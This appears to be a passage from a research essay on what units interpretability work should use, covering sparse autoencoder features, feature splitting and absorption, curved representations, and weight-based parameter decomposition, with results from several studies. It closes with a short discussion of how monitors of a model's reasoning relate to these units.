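Larger dictionaries often replace one general feature with several specific ones, a pattern called feature splitting. Splitting can reveal real distinctions in the model, but it can also happen when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial case by Makelov and colleagues in which all the activations came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. So a large dictionary may have separate features for planning essays, journeys and rhymes even if the model plans them all in the same way.

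Another problem, called absorption, could hide a general feature on the inputs where a researcher would look for it. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for planning and rhyme, and rhyme is present only when the model is planning. When it plans a rhyme, both are present at strength 1. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs a total strength of 2 to describe this activation. A dictionary could instead have a "rhyme" feature that points halfway between the two directions and reconstructs the activation exactly at a strength of about 1.41, while the "planning" feature stays at zero.

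The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary. A researcher using it would find a planning feature that activates on essays and journeys but not on poems, and might wrongly conclude that the model writes poems without planning.

Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. When they suppressed the "short" feature on that word, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply, while suppressing any other feature had little effect. The "short" feature had evidently taken over the information about the letter. By their measure, absorption became more common as dictionaries got larger or sparser, reaching average rates of about 35%. Small dictionaries instead tend to merge features that often occur together.

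Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are basic units. They took a larger and a smaller dictionary trained on the same activations, and added to the smaller one all the larger one's features that had no close counterpart in it. This reduced the reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test whether the features of larger dictionaries can be broken down further, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It accounted for 55% of their variation using about four of its own features per direction. They concluded that many features are combinations of simpler concepts, although they didn't test whether the model uses these simpler parts.

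Features are more stable when researchers keep the dictionary's size fixed and change only its random starting values. In a dictionary of 3,072 features, 94% had a fairly close match in a second dictionary of the same size. Another study that Shi and colleagues review found that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the useful information.

### Dictionaries with random parts

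A feature can also have a convincing label without matching anything in the network well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training they had restricted. The first had fixed random directions, and the second had a fixed random encoder, the part that determines which inputs activate each feature. In the third, each direction could turn by at most 37 degrees from its random starting point. They trained everything else as usual.

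A language model labeled each of 200 features with a description based on texts that activated it. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the feature, a test on which guessing would score 0.5. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. The random encoder did much worse than these scores suggest, as only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

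The table gives results on other tests for one SAE design in Gemma 2 2B. The editing test measures whether researchers can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions near a random start | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
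| Detecting a property from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a property from five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Training the dictionary helps most with reconstructing the activations, and it also helps when a detector can use five features. No single restricted dictionary matches the trained one on every task. The one that matches it at editing does worse at detection, and the one that nearly matches it at single-feature detection does much worse at editing. Makelov and colleagues also found that fixed random directions were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling a known circuit in GPT-2.

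The dictionary whose directions stay near their random starting points is also less random than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given target direction. Turning it 37 degrees towards the target gives them a cosine similarity of about 0.6 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). This may be enough for a feature to respond to a recognisable topic.

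Still, a good label for a "reasoning" feature is weak evidence that the network has such a unit. SAEs can also miss features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while reconstructing 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE could therefore easily miss a feature for a process that a model carries out only occasionally.

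The results of interventions depend less on whether a feature is a real unit of the network. The direction that made Llama 3.1 8B work in steps had that effect whether it was one unit or a mixture of several. Conclusions drawn from what a dictionary lacks are much less reliable. For instance, an inactive planning feature doesn't show that the model isn't planning.

### Curved sets of activations

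Some representations may not suit any list of directions. Shi and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the dictionary's parts are of a different kind from the network's. For example, part of an activation may be spread over so many directions that the sparsity penalty leaves it in the reconstruction error. A network may also store a quantity as a position on a curve, which a dictionary splits into separate features.

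Anthropic researchers found that a model doing a counting task represented the number of characters along a curve in a few dimensions and computed with that curve. Each dictionary feature covered only part of it.

Suppose a model stores a count from 0 to 11 as a position on a circle, like the hours on a clock. A dictionary might cover the circle with six features, centred on 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A count of 3 would then activate the features for 2 and 4 equally, and the list of features would not show that all six represent parts of the same circle.

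To add 3, the network only has to make a quarter turn:

(x, y) → (−y, x)

The turn moves a count of 1 from (0.87, 0.5) to (−0.5, 0.87), the position for 4, and the same turn works for every count. In a description that uses the six features, however, each feature has to activate two others. The feature for 2 activates those for 4 and 6, the feature for 4 activates those for 6 and 8, and so on. A graph of the features would therefore show twelve connections, although the network performs a single turn.

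Engels and colleagues found circular representations of days of the week and months in several language models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. GPT-2 small also has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clean circle doesn't show that a model computes with it. Prieto and colleagues instead explain a circle as the result of compressing twelve correlated features, such as one per month. If so, the basic units could be the twelve features rather than the circle.

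When the curve is the unit of analysis, researchers have to work out which features belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues tried this in Llama 3.1 8B for colours, days and temperatures. They succeeded when they grouped features that tend to be active together, but not when they grouped features with similar directions.

### Dictionaries for passages and steps

An ordinary SAE is poorly suited to studying how a model plans a paragraph, because planning may take hundreds of tokens and the SAE's training treats the tokens as unrelated. Lubana and colleagues show that an SAE also assumes that the expected number of active features stays the same throughout a passage. But real activations vary in more independent ways later in a passage, as the model accumulates context. When there are too few active features to describe this variation, an SAE can represent almost identical activations with quite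 different sets of features.

Temporal Feature Analysis separates the predictable part of an activation from the new part. It uses an attention mechanism to make the prediction and a sparse dictionary only for the new part. The predictable part helped to parse sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, and tracked switches between user and assistant in a conversation. The new part gave features that researchers could label much as they do with an SAE.

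A mode such as "checking the last result" might appear in the predictable part once it has lasted for several tokens. But the start and outcome of the check would be new, so the process could be split between the two parts. The predictable part also includes everything else that changes slowly, such as the topic and the writer's style.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* uses an encoder to describe a whole reasoning step, based on that step and the earlier ones. A decoder then has to write out the current step from the description and the earlier steps. Because the decoder already has the earlier steps, the description only needs to contain what is new.

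On school mathematics, predictors that used these descriptions were 79–81% accurate at identifying whether a step was correct, compared with 74% for predictors that used an ordinary SAE's features combined over the step. On a harder set of problems, the ordinary features did slightly better, at 87% compared with 83–86%. When predicting a step's length, the typical error was about 2 tokens with the step descriptions and 26 with the ordinary features.

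The error in length is small partly because the encoder has already read the step that the decoder has to reproduce. Because the encoder reads the finished step, the results don't establish the paper's interpretation that models partly know whether a step is correct while writing it. The encoder and decoder also start as copies of small language models and are then trained further, partly on solutions that GPT-4 wrote. Their features therefore mainly describe written steps and provide little direct evidence about the process inside the model that wrote them.

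### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition instead splits a network's weights into components and tries to find which ones the network needs on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

The basic unit in VPD is a subcomponent of one weight matrix. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the input and writes along one direction in the output. The quarter turn from (x, y) to (−y, x) needs two subcomponents. One reads x and writes it as the new second number, and the other reads y and writes −y as the new first number. Most counts need both, so a further step could group them into a single component for "add 3", a unit that a dictionary of activations doesn't have.

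VPD has four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's actual weights.
- As few components as possible matter on any one input.
- Any set of components that includes the ones that matter is enough to produce the right output.
- Each component involves as little computation as possible.

The third requirement guards against components that only seem unnecessary. Suppose two components cause large errors that cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing just one makes the output wrong. To be sure that 20 components are unnecessary, a researcher would have to try more than a million combinations. An earlier method tested random combinations, while VPD searches for the ones that make the output worst.

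Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The components in its attention layers typically spanned several heads, so neither a single head nor a single feature would have been the right unit for those computations. For example, one pair of components detects "it" together with a form of "to be". The researchers also traced how the model chooses between gendered pronouns and when it closes a bracket, and changed its predictions about emotions by editing components by hand.

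The method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. If it used all of them every time, there would be no separate parts to find.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that deals more directly with a process with several steps. A two-layer network was trained on sequences in which a marker appeared twice, the second time at the end, and had to repeat the token that followed the first marker. The network first records, at the position of that token, what came before it. At the final marker, it then uses this record to find the token and copy it.

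The decomposition recovered both steps, with one component in each of five weight matrices and eleven in a sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token. Even this simple process, called induction, therefore consisted of sixteen components across two layers.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one component made "golf" much less likely for Woods, but the model could still name Woods as the most famous athlete in golf. The component therefore seems to have helped the model recall the sport from the athlete, but not the athlete from the sport. This operation is narrow, but it resembles a step in a process much more than a feature for golf would.

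### Connecting weights to features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) combines the two approaches by training a sparse dictionary of activations and a decomposition of a weight matrix together, with one weight component for each feature. When a feature is active, its component switches on, and the active components together have to reproduce the matrix's output. Researchers can then describe each component by the features it reads or writes.

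The tests covered one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen3 8B. In one test, a language model was given four texts that activated one component and one text that activated another, and had to pick out the odd one. For Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20% with VPD, which is chance. VPD's components also overlapped much more in the tokens that activated them. This is evidence that the new method works better than VPD on larger models, although one matrix per model is a small sample.

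A possible drawback is that the components depend on a sparse dictionary, which could split or absorb features. VPD requires that removing any combination of unnecessary components preserve the output, which should discourage splitting. Cao and colleagues left out this requirement after finding that it had mixed or negative effects.

They also used the method on a well-known circuit for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The circuit detects that "John" appears twice, suppresses that name and copies the other. The method recovered components for these steps in different attention heads and showed how those components feed into one another, without using labels from earlier studies of the circuit.

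That is an algorithmic description in Marr's sense, with representations, steps and the weights that carry them out. But it doesn't describe anything as abstract as planning or backtracking. None of these weight decompositions isolates such a process in a large model, and they were mostly tested on simpler behaviour. If one did, I would expect it to find a group of components rather than a single one. The evidence would be convincing if the model needed that group whenever it backtracked, in algebra as well as in code, but not when it merely wrote "wait" without backtracking. One advantage of weights is that a model uses the same ones at every token, so a component could take part in a process repeatedly even as the activations changed.

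### What researchers need a unit for

The right unit also depends on what the researcher wants to use it for. Lindsey says the Anthropic team moved towards safety research partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team now works on detecting misaligned behaviour from activations and finding the causes of particular incidents, and studies how models think at different levels of abstraction. A year earlier, Smith and colleagues described a similar move at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific problems.

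A monitor for a known kind of reasoning needs to detect it reliably, which doesn't require identifying the units the network itself uses. Shi and colleagues review a test on 500 named concepts in which detectors trained on labelled examples did better than SAE features. Dictionaries are more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. To find out why a model made a mistake, or whether it will make the same one elsewhere, researchers also need to know the steps in its computation.

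The table matches each kind of claim to a suitable unit and to the evidence that would support it.

| Claim | Suitable unit | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A text is about reasoning or contains its usual phrases | A dictionary feature, or a trained detector if the target is known | It responds correctly to varied texts and paraphrases |
| The model has worked out a particular value | A feature or group of features, or a whole curve if the value lies on one | Swapping the value changes the answer as predicted |
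| Something starts or sustains a way of working | A direction, whether or not a dictionary contains it | Steering and suppression have effects that random directions and opening words can't explain |
| Something selects an operation | A direction together with the later parts that respond to it | One swap works on many inputs and fails when those later parts are disabled |
| A state lasts for many tokens | A feature for a passage or step, or the predictable part of the activations | It survives changes of wording, and altering it changes later steps |
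| A part carries out one step | A transcoder feature or weight component, with its inputs and outputs | Removing it damages that step and leaves others intact |
| The model carries out a whole process | A circuit of features and weight components, including any text the model writes and reads back | The circuit predicts new interventions and mistakes |
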